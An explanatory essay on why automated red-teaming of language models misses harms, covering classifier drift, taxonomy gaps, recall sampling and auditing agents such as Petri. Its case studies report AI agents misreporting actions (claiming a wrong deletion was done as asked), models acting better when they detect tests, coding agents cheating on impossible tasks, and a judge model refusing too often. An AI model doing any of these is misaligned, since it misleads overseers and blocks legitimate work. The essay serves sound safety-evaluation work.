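An invented example shows how revising a classifier can create a false trend. A company has stored 1,000 replies from a red-teaming run. Sixty are threats, 40 explain how to burgle a house and 900 are harmless. The company's old classifier has no category for illicit advice. The new version adds one, and retraining has also made it more accurate on threats and less likely to raise false alarms.

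| Stored replies | Number | Flagged by old version | Flagged by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 60 | 45 | 51 |
| Burglary instructions | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Harmless | 900 | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) | 92 (9.2%) |

The success rate rises from 7.2% to 9.2% although every reply is the same. If the company had tested last year's chatbot with the old version and an equally safe new chatbot with the new version, it would have reported a 28% increase in successful attacks.

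The total also combines two opposite effects. Suppose the new version flags the burglary instructions only under the new category, while its nine false alarms all fall under old categories. Ignoring the new category then leaves 60 successes, or 6.0%. Retraining lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, and the new category raised it by 3.2. A company that looked only at the old categories would have reported an improvement, which would also be false.

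The new version is still more accurate. Its success rate of 9.2% is closer to the true rate of 10%, and 83 of the 92 successes it counts are real, compared with 45 of the old version's 72. The company would be right to upgrade, as long as it doesn't compare figures from different versions.

### Updating without losing the comparison

Developers have good reasons to keep updating classifiers. People invent new slurs and new ways to disguise old ones, so a classifier that never changed would gradually miss more of them, and it would keep its original mistakes. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model improved on the previous one by 42% in a test of 40 languages, and more than sixfold in Telugu. A red team that kept the old model for consistency would have continued to miss a lot of harmful text in Telugu.

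This is a strong argument for updates, but it doesn't justify making them silently. Hartmann and colleagues say that changes in slurs and coded language warranted retraining Perspective. They object to the lack of version numbers and records, which left researchers unable to tell whether the classifier or the text had changed.

Version pinning avoids that confusion. The team names an exact version of the classifier in every request and records it with the result, along with the category text, the cut-off and the date. Pinning matters during a run as well as between runs. If the model behind a "latest" name changes halfway through training, the attacker's early and late rewards come from different versions of the classifier, and a sudden rise in the success rate may not mean that the attacks improved.

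Rescoring old replies lets the team upgrade its classifier and still compare runs. The team scores the replies from its previous run and its latest one with both the old and new versions of the classifier. Comparing the two runs under the same version shows whether the chatbot has changed, and comparing the two versions on the same replies shows how much the classifier has changed. The team doesn't need access to the old chatbot, only to its replies and whatever context the classifier reads. It can then use the new version to reward its next search, so that the attacker is also rewarded for finding harms in any new categories.

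Rescoring everything may be too expensive for a large benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever the benchmark adds a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers rescore all the earlier models and label or remove any results they can't update. The control set has to include every kind of harm the benchmark reports, since a set of insults would be unlikely to reveal that a classifier had become more lenient about medical advice.

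A team that uses a hosted classifier has limited time to compare its old and new versions. The two versions of OpenAI's service overlapped for 13 months, but only six of those came after OpenAI announced the old version's shutdown. A team that red-teamed once a year and missed those six months could no longer have reproduced its old scores. It could still have rescored the old replies with the new version if it had saved them. If it had saved only the success rate, it would have had to attack the old chatbot again, assuming it was still available.

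## What deployed systems have shown

In the tests above, researchers created the gaps by deleting categories or withholding topics. Customers, testers and users of deployed systems have found harms that nobody left out on purpose. Their reports can show that a gap existed, but not how common gaps are, because gaps that nobody notices go unreported. The reports also seldom show whether a different category list would have led an automated search to the harm, and two of the most detailed come from companies describing their own products.

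### Gaps that customers found

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guard model that screens requests to and replies from other companies' chatbots. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Sangfor, describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how the company keeps the model up to date. The version deployed on 30 March 2026 was trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English, and over the next three months it missed various kinds of harmful text.

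Ming and colleagues describe six kinds in detail. Three were jailbreak techniques, which disguise a familiar harm. The others were harms in plain language that the model had never learned to recognise:

- territorial misinformation, such as a question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea
- physical-harm misinformation, such as advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas
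- gambling facilitation, such as a question about which way of sizing bets in a dice game is more scientific

Sangfor learned of gaps in the harm taxonomy mainly from its customers. A bank, for example, noticed that the guard model was letting through requests for help with gambling.

Ming and colleagues place each of the three harms in one of Sangfor's ten broad categories, so these weren't purely taxonomy gaps. The national security category explicitly includes violations of territorial sovereignty. The model lacked examples of these harms, so adding categories would probably not have helped without new training data. An attacker model rewarded by this classifier could have missed the same harms even though the taxonomy nominally covered them.

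The ten categories follow the content rules of the place where the product operates. A red team elsewhere might treat the claim about Chongqing as an ordinary factual mistake.

### A score for unfamiliar text

Customers report only the harms they recognise, so Sangfor added an automatic signal for harms that nobody has named yet. The signal starts with an embedding model, which turns each conversation into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge.

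The novelty score of a conversation x is its average distance from the ten most similar examples in the guard model's training data:

```
s(x) = (1/10) · Σ [ 1 − cos(x, x′) ]
```

The sum runs over those ten examples, x′. If their cosine similarities with x average 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the average is 0.5, because the training data contains nothing much like x, the score is 0.5.

To set the cut-off, the program scores every training example against the rest of the training data and takes the 99th percentile. It keeps live conversations that score above the cut-off and groups similar ones into clusters. When a cluster reaches 30 conversations, Sangfor's security staff review it and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. After each retraining, the program recalculates the cut-off, so a harm that the guard model has learned no longer looks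 novel.

The later steps are necessary because the score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of it would pass the cut-off, which is 10,000 conversations in every million. Requiring clusters removes most of the oddities, but also any harm that appears fewer than 30 times. The score may also be low for harmful text on a familiar subject. Bad advice about a gas leak shares most of its vocabulary with good advice, so a model trained on plenty of good advice might give the bad advice a low score.

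This approach still has an advantage over finding gaps with a second classifier, because the novelty score doesn't depend on any classifier's definition of harm. Ming and colleagues criticise an earlier system that relied on a second classifier, since harms that both classifiers miss are never found. However, they don't report how many gaps the novelty score found that customers hadn't already noticed, so its practical value is uncertain.

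### Before and after retraining

After staff confirm a new harm, language models write about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmful, and half are harmless texts on the same subject, such as a question about how banks detect illegal transfers. Other programs check the examples and keep those that are difficult for the guard model, plus some easier ones. Sangfor then retrains the model on these and all its earlier data. The table gives F1 before and after the round that dealt with each harm, with Llama Guard 3 8B for comparison.

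| Harm | Sangfor's original model | After retraining | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6% | 99.0% | 0.9% |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0% | 99.2% | 66.7% |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.4% | 98.6% | 28.8% |

For gambling, the original model caught 152 of 357 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 71 of 399 harmless ones. The retrained model caught 353 and wrongly flagged 6. On all three harms, the original model had a lower F1 than a program that flagged everything, which would score 69% for territorial misinformation, 82% for physical-harm misinformation and 64% for gambling.

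The original scores probably exaggerate how badly the model did in everyday use. Sangfor built the tests largely from harmful traffic that its guard model had missed and harmless traffic that it had wrongly flagged, so difficult cases are overrepresented and the tests can't be used to estimate what share of all conversations involved gambling. The scores after retraining may also be too high, because the same staff defined each harm for the training data and helped build the tests. Llama Guard scored low partly because it handles mixed Chinese and English traffic poorly, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge.

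From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new scenarios, and the automated system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to the staff. A scenario counts as closed when its F1 reaches 95% and no earlier scenario has lost more than 5 points. Each of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas retraining by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

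This is an impressive record of repairing gaps, but the 15 scenarios include jailbreaks, so that count doesn't show how often new kinds of harm appeared.

### What Microsoft's testers looked for

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations on the company's products. They argue that red teams can't rely on safety benchmarks when a model gains a new ability, because benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". In those cases, the team looks for new harms before customers encounter them by exploring what the model can do, helping to define new categories of harm and building tests for them.

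Newer models may be more persuasive than older chatbots, so Bullwinkel and colleagues examined how a scammer could use one. They got a leading model to accept a scam as its objective, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Fraud is an old harm that some category lists already include, but their contribution was to ask what a scammer could now automate. They present the system as a proof of concept and don't report how many people it would have fooled.

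Another of their cases shows a harm that no single output contains. The team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled the genders by hand. One picture of a female secretary and a male boss is unobjectionable, but if nearly all 50 show the same pairing, the generator is reproducing a stereotype. A classifier that scores one image at a time could not detect this pattern, even if its list of harms included gender bias.

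The team does use automation, including language models that score replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that these models work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations the team needed outside experts to judge the replies.

All this is good evidence that people can find harms that existing tests don't cover. It is weaker evidence that an automated search would have missed them, because the team didn't run one with a standard category list for comparison. The paper presents only five case studies and doesn't give the number of new categories the team defined.

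### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harms become visible only after many messages. Microsoft's team tested for these by playing distressed users in long conversations, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who said they intended to harm themselves. Because it's hard to say exactly when a sympathetic reply becomes a risky one, the team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines with examples of acceptable and risky behaviour.

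Recent US lawsuits allege that this kind of harm has already happened. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, arguing that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then abuses that trust by reinforcing their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, partly blaming ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the feature reinforced whatever personal information people shared and drew them "further and further into engagement".

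*Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania attributes severe psychiatric harm to prolonged use of ChatGPT.

An automated search would struggle to find harm that builds up gradually over a long conversation. Suppose a user suspects that the neighbours are signalling with their porch light. The chatbot first calls this an interesting pattern. Twenty messages later it suggests keeping a log, and after fifty it remarks that few people are so observant. If the classifier scores each reply separately at 0.05, the attacker receives almost no reward for the whole conversation. Even if the classifier had a suitable category and read the whole conversation, the search would have to let conversations run long enough for the harm to appear. The attackers that Belaire and colleagues trained had five turns, and Sangfor's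 system handles only single requests and single exchanges.

A group of state attorneys general has in effect proposed such a category in a letter recommending that AI companies test models for "sycophantic or delusional outputs" before release, as California Insider's *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say* reports. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google under fire* quotes their description of past incidents, in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they weren't delusional. A definition that includes such reassurance would be useful, because it sounds kind and would probably score as harmless under most existing categories.

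The lawsuits are allegations, and they rest on fewer independent accounts than the number of states suggests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition cites incidents from other people's lawsuits.

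The states are also suing under consumer protection laws, so they could win by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Such a win wouldn't establish which harms OpenAI's internal classifiers covered or whether its red teaming had looked for delusions. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

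### Harm in what an agent does

The states also complain about harmful actions by software agents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are researchers at Meta, tested their own method of searching for such harms. They used a simulation instead of a deployed product, so their results show what can go wrong but not what has gone wrong in practice.

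The simulation had 914 tools across 30 services, such as email, payments and messaging. The search first links two tools whenever one can produce something the other needs. For example, it links a tool that creates documents to one that shares them. It then picks a tool that could cause a particular harm and works backwards along the links to build a chain of steps. Finally, a language model writes an innocent request and a starting situation in which carrying out the chain could cause the harm. There must be a safe way to complete the request, and the user must not have asked for or authorised the harm.

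In one scenario, a user asked an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent posted the customer's address and payment details to the billing channel, which an outside debt collection company could also read. The same message would have been harmless in an internal channel, so to tell the two cases apart, a classifier would have needed information about who could read the channel as well as the text.

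An agent's own account of its actions can also be wrong. Jung and colleagues tested another method, and in one of its scenarios an agent was supposed to delete a test item but instead deleted an unrelated comment from a live project. It then reported that it had done what the user asked. A classifier that read only this report would have seen a routine confirmation.

Jung and colleagues had two language models judge the recorded actions and their results, and told them not to accept the agent's claims as proof that an action was safe or authorised. A scenario counted as harmful only if both judges agreed. Both judged 192 of 1,000 scenarios harmful, with rates from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. An earlier method, in which a language model proposes the chains of tools, found 105 harmful scenarios and used on average 14% of the tools per target, compared with 42% for Jung and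 colleagues' method.

Both judges found evidence of harm in the agent's response to the first request in only 11 of the 1,000 scenarios. A search that stopped after that response would have missed most of the harm. The program kept adapting its follow-up requests until harm occurred or it reached the turn limit, so this doesn't prove that long conversations are themselves more dangerous.

Judges can also disagree a lot when they assess actions. Here, the judges had the same record of what each agent did but often differed on whether the scenario met the criteria. If one judge's verdict had been enough, the average rate would have been 43.1% instead of 19.2%.

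This approach still needs a category list. Each search began from one of ten listed harms, including data loss, economic harm and unauthorised access, so it was least likely to find harms outside those ten. The scoring was less restrictive because the judges decided whether harm had occurred separately from deciding its category. In 11 of the 192 harmful scenarios, they agreed that the agent had done harm but didn't agree on any category, and those scenarios still counted as successes.

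## How to audit a red-teaming pipeline for blind spots

To find what the search misses, auditors have to examine the replies that the scoring classifier passed and the subjects that the attacker never raised. The table lists six steps in the order a team would take them.

| Step | Blind spots it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the category list with an independent list | Taxonomy gaps and definition gaps |
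| 2. Score known harmful examples from listed and unlisted categories | Classifier errors on listed harms, and how often the classifier misses unlisted ones |
| 3. Have people label a random sample of replies scored harmless | All three causes, if the misses are common enough |
| 4. Add a judge with different categories and review the disagreements | Classifier errors, and any gap that the new judge's list fills |
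| 5. Look for unfamiliar clusters of replies | Mostly taxonomy gaps, including harms that nobody has named |
| 6. Publish the list, version, threshold and untested harms | None directly, but outsiders can then spot gaps |

### Checking the list and trying it on known harms

The independent list in step 1 should come from a different source than the classifier's list. Comparing Llama Guard 4 with AILuminate would reveal little, because one list largely derives from the other. Customer complaints, incident reports and the laws that apply to the product are better sources. Two people separately check each harm against the classifier's written definitions and record it as covered, partly covered or absent. They then check each harm against the attack goals in the same way, because a harm that no goal mentions may never come up, even if the classifier would detect it.

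This takes little more than reading time, but the definitions don't fully determine what the classifier flags. So in step 2, the team collects examples of each harm, say 50 harmful replies and 50 harmless ones on the same subject, and runs the classifier on all of them. The replies should ideally come from the model under test, because a classifier's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. If the classifier flags 45 of 50 threats, its detection rate for similar threats is probably between 79% and 96%. If it flags privacy violations no more often than harmless replies about private people, the search gets little useful signal about privacy. The team should also keep the raw scores, because a search can move toward higher-scoring replies even when their scores are below the threshold.

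An auditor first has to check whether the test prompts violate the policy they are meant to violate. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 prompts that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A prompt in the adult category only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A classifier would be right to pass a factual answer to that question, but an auditor who hadn't checked the prompt would record a blind spot.

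### Reading what the classifier passed

Known examples cover only the harms the team has thought of. In step 3, people read a random sample of the replies the classifier scored as harmless. They should first decide whether each reply could cause harm, and only then consult the category definitions to find out why the classifier missed the harmful ones. Raters who start from the classifier's own taxonomy, as those in the Rainbow Teaming study did, will mostly find classifier errors rather than gaps in the taxonomy. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction between measurement error, where a judge misapplies the definition of success, and a conceptual gap, where the definition is poor. They point out that a judge could detect the word "hibiscus" with perfect accuracy, but the presence of that word would be a terrible definition of undesirable behaviour.

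Suppose a run produced 100,000 replies and the classifier flagged 4,000, of which 90%, or 3,600, are truly harmful. People read 600 of the other 96,000 and find six harmful ones, which is 1%. Recall, the share of all harmful replies that the classifier flagged, follows from these figures:

```
harmful replies missed ≈ 96,000 × 6/600 = 960
recall ≈ 3,600 / (3,600 + 960) = 79%
```

This estimate is rough because it rests on only six harmful replies. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 440 to 2,080 missed harmful replies, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 89%. Reading 2,400 replies and finding 24 harmful ones would narrow the range for recall to between 72% and 85%. Even if none of the 600 replies had been harmful, there could still be as many as 480 harmful ones among the 96,000, at 95% confidence.

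Overall accuracy would hide the problem. This classifier gives the right verdict on 98.6% of the replies, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 95.4% of them. EU law requires social media companies to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that the companies should report recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

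The time needed to estimate recall depends on how rare the misses are. If two readers each spend two minutes on every reply, 600 replies take 40 hours of combined reading time. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a web filter for hate speech that is right 95% of the time. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech, so finding one page that the filter missed would require inspecting about 20,000 random pages. At the same pace, that would take the two readers more than 1,300 hours combined.

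Stratified sampling requires less reading. The team sorts the unflagged replies into bands by score, reads a larger share of the bands where misses seem likely, and weights the results by the size of each band. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that this was an efficient way to estimate recall. But an unlisted harm may score as low as small talk, so the team can't neglect the lowest band. Suppose 6,000 of the unflagged replies score between 0.1 and 0.5, and 90,000 score lower. If people read 300 from each band and find 15 harmful replies in the upper band and one in the lower, the estimate is 300 missed harms in each. The estimate for the lower band depends on a single reply, even though that band is the most likely to contain the unlisted harms.

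### Sampling beyond the search

A sample of the search's own replies still understates the gap, because training steers the attacker away from unlisted harms. Suppose a classifier flagged all the listed harms in the earlier worked example and none of the unlisted ones. Its recall would be 50% on replies to the untrained model's prompts, where the two kinds of harm are equally common. After training with β at 0.1, its recall would be 99.98%, even though it would still miss every unlisted harm.

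The team should therefore repeat the sampling on real traffic and on prompts the attacker generated before it was trained. These prompts are easy to produce, but they include only what a language model tends to generate. Real traffic includes long conversations and unplanned uses, although harm is usually rarer there and reading users' conversations raises privacy problems.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports an audit of this kind on the social network Bluesky. People checked posts that the moderation service had flagged and found a precision of 0.94 for nudity and 0.92 for self-harm. To measure recall, they labelled a random sample from the stream of all posts, because the flagged posts don't include those the service missed.

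A team also has to decide when it has read enough. The Good–Turing estimator, a statistical method from 1953, estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of items seen. If the six harmful replies were four privacy leaks, one encouragement to gamble and one invented conviction, two kinds appeared once, so about one further reply in 300 would contain a new kind of harm. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to count situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

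The Good–Turing estimate can mislead a team that recalculates it after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low, because one lucky batch can end the test too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

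The guarantee depends on the team drawing test inputs independently from the system's actual use after release, or correcting for a known difference between the two. A trained attacker's prompts wouldn't normally qualify, because the team doesn't know how often users would write anything similar. The bound also covers only failures that the labellers recognise, and it limits how often new failures occur but not how bad they are. A bound of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 sessions with a new failure in every million.

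### Adding a second judge

Wan and colleagues found that judges tend to disagree on the replies that matter most, so those disagreements are a good place to look for missed harms. In step 4, a second judge with different categories scores the same replies, and people review the cases where the two verdicts differ.

The overlap between the judges' findings also gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them and check how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers use capture–recapture to estimate how many defects their inspectors have overlooked. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on that use.

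Suppose people confirm 300 of the harms that judge A flagged and 200 of those that judge B flagged, with 120 in common. B therefore caught 120 of A's 300, or 40%. If B also caught 40% of all the harms, its 200 imply a total of 500:

```
total ≈ 300 × 200 / 120 = 500
```

| | B flagged | B passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| A passed | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

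Together the judges found 380 harms, which leaves an estimated 120 that both missed.

This calculation assumes that A's chance of catching a harm doesn't depend on whether B catches it. The assumption fails when both judges share an omission. If the target also encouraged users' delusions in 250 replies, and neither judge recognised that harm, the counts would still be 300, 200 and 120. The estimate would stay at 500 although the true total was 750, and it would be the same if there were 2,500 such replies. Only people reading replies that both judges passed could discover the omission.

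Partly similar judges also make the estimate too low, because they catch the same easy harms and miss the same hard ones. HarmBench's two classifiers, for example, made many of the same errors. Very different category lists make the estimate too high. If only A covers privacy and only B covers misinformation, they'll find fewer harms in common. With 60 in common instead of 120, the estimate would double to 1,000.

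A judge chosen to reveal gaps is therefore poorly suited to this calculation. The team can make a separate estimate for each category that both lists cover, and use the remaining disagreements only to look for gaps.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* that random sampling may miss the rare cases where a classifier is confident but wrong. These mistakes are often called **unknown unknowns**, and Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find them. Workers submitted web pages they thought would fool a classifier for hate speech or adult content, earning a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake.

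The early versions worked badly. Workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the program began showing the classifier's verdict immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then separated the search for missed harms from the search for false alarms, and paid larger bonuses the more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer.

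In the final version, 27% of the hate-speech submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of a random sample stratified by score. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence. A new model could learn to recognise the errors workers found, which suggests that they followed patterns rather than being isolated.

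A red team could pay people for prompts that draw out harmful replies the classifier scores close to zero. This would reverse the attacker model's usual reward. The submissions wouldn't show how common the misses are, because the workers choose what to submit. This method also works best for harms that somebody can name in the instructions, so it finds classifier errors and definition gaps more readily than harms nobody has thought of.

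### Clusters and missing subjects

In step 5, a program helps choose what people read. Sangfor's novelty score, for example, picks out conversations unlike the guard model's training data and groups them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to divide limited human labelling among such groups. A program sorts items into groups by content and by the classifier's confidence, and a person labels one item from each group. The program then samples more from the groups that have revealed the most mistakes, while still trying groups it has sampled little.

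One test used a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The program soon concentrated on pictures of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped pictures of white cats. It outperformed random selection, but it could get labels for 20% of the items. For the 96,000 unflagged replies in the sampling example, that would mean reading 19,200.

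Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that mistakes cluster together and that the available features can separate them. This may not hold for medical advice, since a dangerous dose and a safe one can differ by a single digit.

In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) point out another weakness. The program gets the same reward for a near-duplicate of a known mistake as for a new kind, so it tends to keep searching a group where it has already found mistakes. In their test on pictures of cats and dogs, the best possible policy of this type first found five very similar mistakes, mostly tabby cats near a cage. Automated attackers repeat themselves for much the same reason. Bansal and Weld instead reward mistakes that represent parts of the data that earlier finds don't explain, and this produced a more varied set.

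Clustering can only group what a run has produced. A study first posted in December 2025 offers a way to look for subjects that a test leaves out. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Each feature, or concept, has a short description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". For each concept, they calculate how well a test covers it:

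```
coverage = total activation of this concept / average total over all concepts
```

The totals cover all the items in the test and are adjusted for length. A value of 1 is average, and a value near 0 means that the test hardly covers the concept. A second measure averages the model's scores on the test, giving more weight to items that activate the concept more strongly. If the model fails an item that activates the concept at 0.8 and passes one that activates it at 0.2, the model's score on that concept is 0.2.

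For Llama 3.1 8B, ten common benchmarks together missed 314 concepts entirely. Several involved the assistant explaining its limits or asking for more information, and others concerned legal compliance.

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method with garak, an open-source red-teaming kit. They selected 11 of garak's 33 categories because their method doesn't test jailbreaks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
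|---|---|---|
| Weak categories according to garak | 3 | 9 |
| Of these, also weak according to the competency-gaps method | 3 | 9 |
| Categories weak only according to the competency-gaps method | 6 | 2 |
| Weak concepts outside garak's categories | More than 8,000 | More than 10,000 |

The method's perfect agreement with garak's findings could be largely due to chance. A language model matched each garak category to a set of concepts, and the study's examples suggest that a few weak concepts could mark a whole category as weak. Gemma's dictionary has about 16,000 concepts. If 10,000 are weak, five chosen at random would include at least one weak concept more than 99% of the time. For Llama, with about 45,000 concepts, the figure would be about 60%. Many of the extra concepts also aren't harms, such as dates, personal names and casual ways of listing alternatives.

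The coverage measure is more useful than the performance measure for a blind-spot audit. A team could apply it to its attack prompts and the replies, then look for harm-related concepts that rarely appear. The performance measure would depend on the scoring classifier's verdicts, so it would count any harm the classifier misses as good behaviour.

The calculation takes little compute compared with running the benchmarks, and a team can use another model's autoencoder if its own model has none. But the method can't find concepts that the model doesn't represent, and low performance may only mean that a concept appears in difficult questions. People also have to read thousands of descriptions or trust a language model to shorten the list.

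### Auditing agents with open-ended judges

An auditing agent is a language model that plans and runs tests instead of training against a single score. Anthropic released a widely used one, Petri, in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

The user provides a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An auditor model invents the details, simulates any tools and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, with written reasons.

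These longer, more varied tests should reach some harms that single prompts miss. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes more than 170 built-in seeds, including one about flattering a user during a manic episode. One of the judge's 38 built-in dimensions is whether the target did something "concretely concerning or dangerous", so the judge could flag a harm that has no category.

Somebody still has to write the lists of seeds and dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could elicit each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Petri also selects the most concerning transcripts for people to review, so they may never read the ones where the judge underrated a harm. A team should therefore sample low-scoring transcripts too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Petri's judges often share underlying models with the targets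 and may inherit their biases, so the choice of judge also matters.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Meridian Labs estimates that a full default run takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount.

Some target models detect that they're being tested and may behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter for unrealistic messages, which together reduced signs of this awareness by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But the more realistic scenarios made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some targets missed them.

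An auditor's results can also depend heavily on what it reads beforehand. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. For one pair of auditor and target, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so its description of cheating probably helped the auditor more than the records did. For another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor's tests were poor.

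Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, with three others because it refused too often. The new judges agreed moderately well, with scores between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also dropped the harmful-instruction results from one auditor, GPT-5.6, after safeguards blocked many of its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. If auditors and judges refuse to handle severe harms, the audit has a blind spot where a mistake could matter most.

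The choice of auditing tool can greatly affect the results. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents an auditing agent that works with real command-line agents, whereas Petri simulates all tool results. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Petri's score for harm and risk was 13.0 and ANCHOR's was 82.1. Petri still scored only 12.9 when it was given the same tasks as ANCHOR and a stronger auditor. ANCHOR's developers ran the comparison on their own tasks, which may have favoured their tool, but a team that used only Petri could have reached a very different conclusion about the model than one that used ANCHOR.

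A team can test its tools by planting a fault. Anthropic did this for Bloom, a companion to Petri that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. It instructed models to display ten quirks, and for nine of them Bloom could tell the altered model from the normal one. Because Bloom's users specify the behaviour to look for, this tests detection, not discovery. For a blind-spot audit, one group could secretly give the target a harmful habit that the category list doesn't cover. Another group would then run the whole pipeline and see whether they noticed the habit.

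### What to publish

In step 6, the team publishes the full text of the categories, the classifier's exact version, the threshold and the rule for turning attempts into a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed published studies and often found the definition of the success rate ambiguous and the calculation missing from the code. Such problems are usually impossible to correct later unless the company kept detailed records.

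The audit report should give the random sample's size, the result with its confidence interval, and the source of the replies. The source matters because a classifier with 79% recall on replies elicited by a trained attacker may not have 79% recall on ordinary traffic. The report should also name each harm that wasn't tested, as in "We did not test for encouragement of delusions in conversations longer than five turns", instead of giving a general warning that testing was incomplete.

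A company may worry that publishing a list of untested subjects would help people misuse its model. It can reduce that risk by leaving out prompts and replies, and by giving the details of the most dangerous subjects only to outside auditors. Withholding the whole list would leave customers to assume that a low attack success rate covers harms nobody tested.
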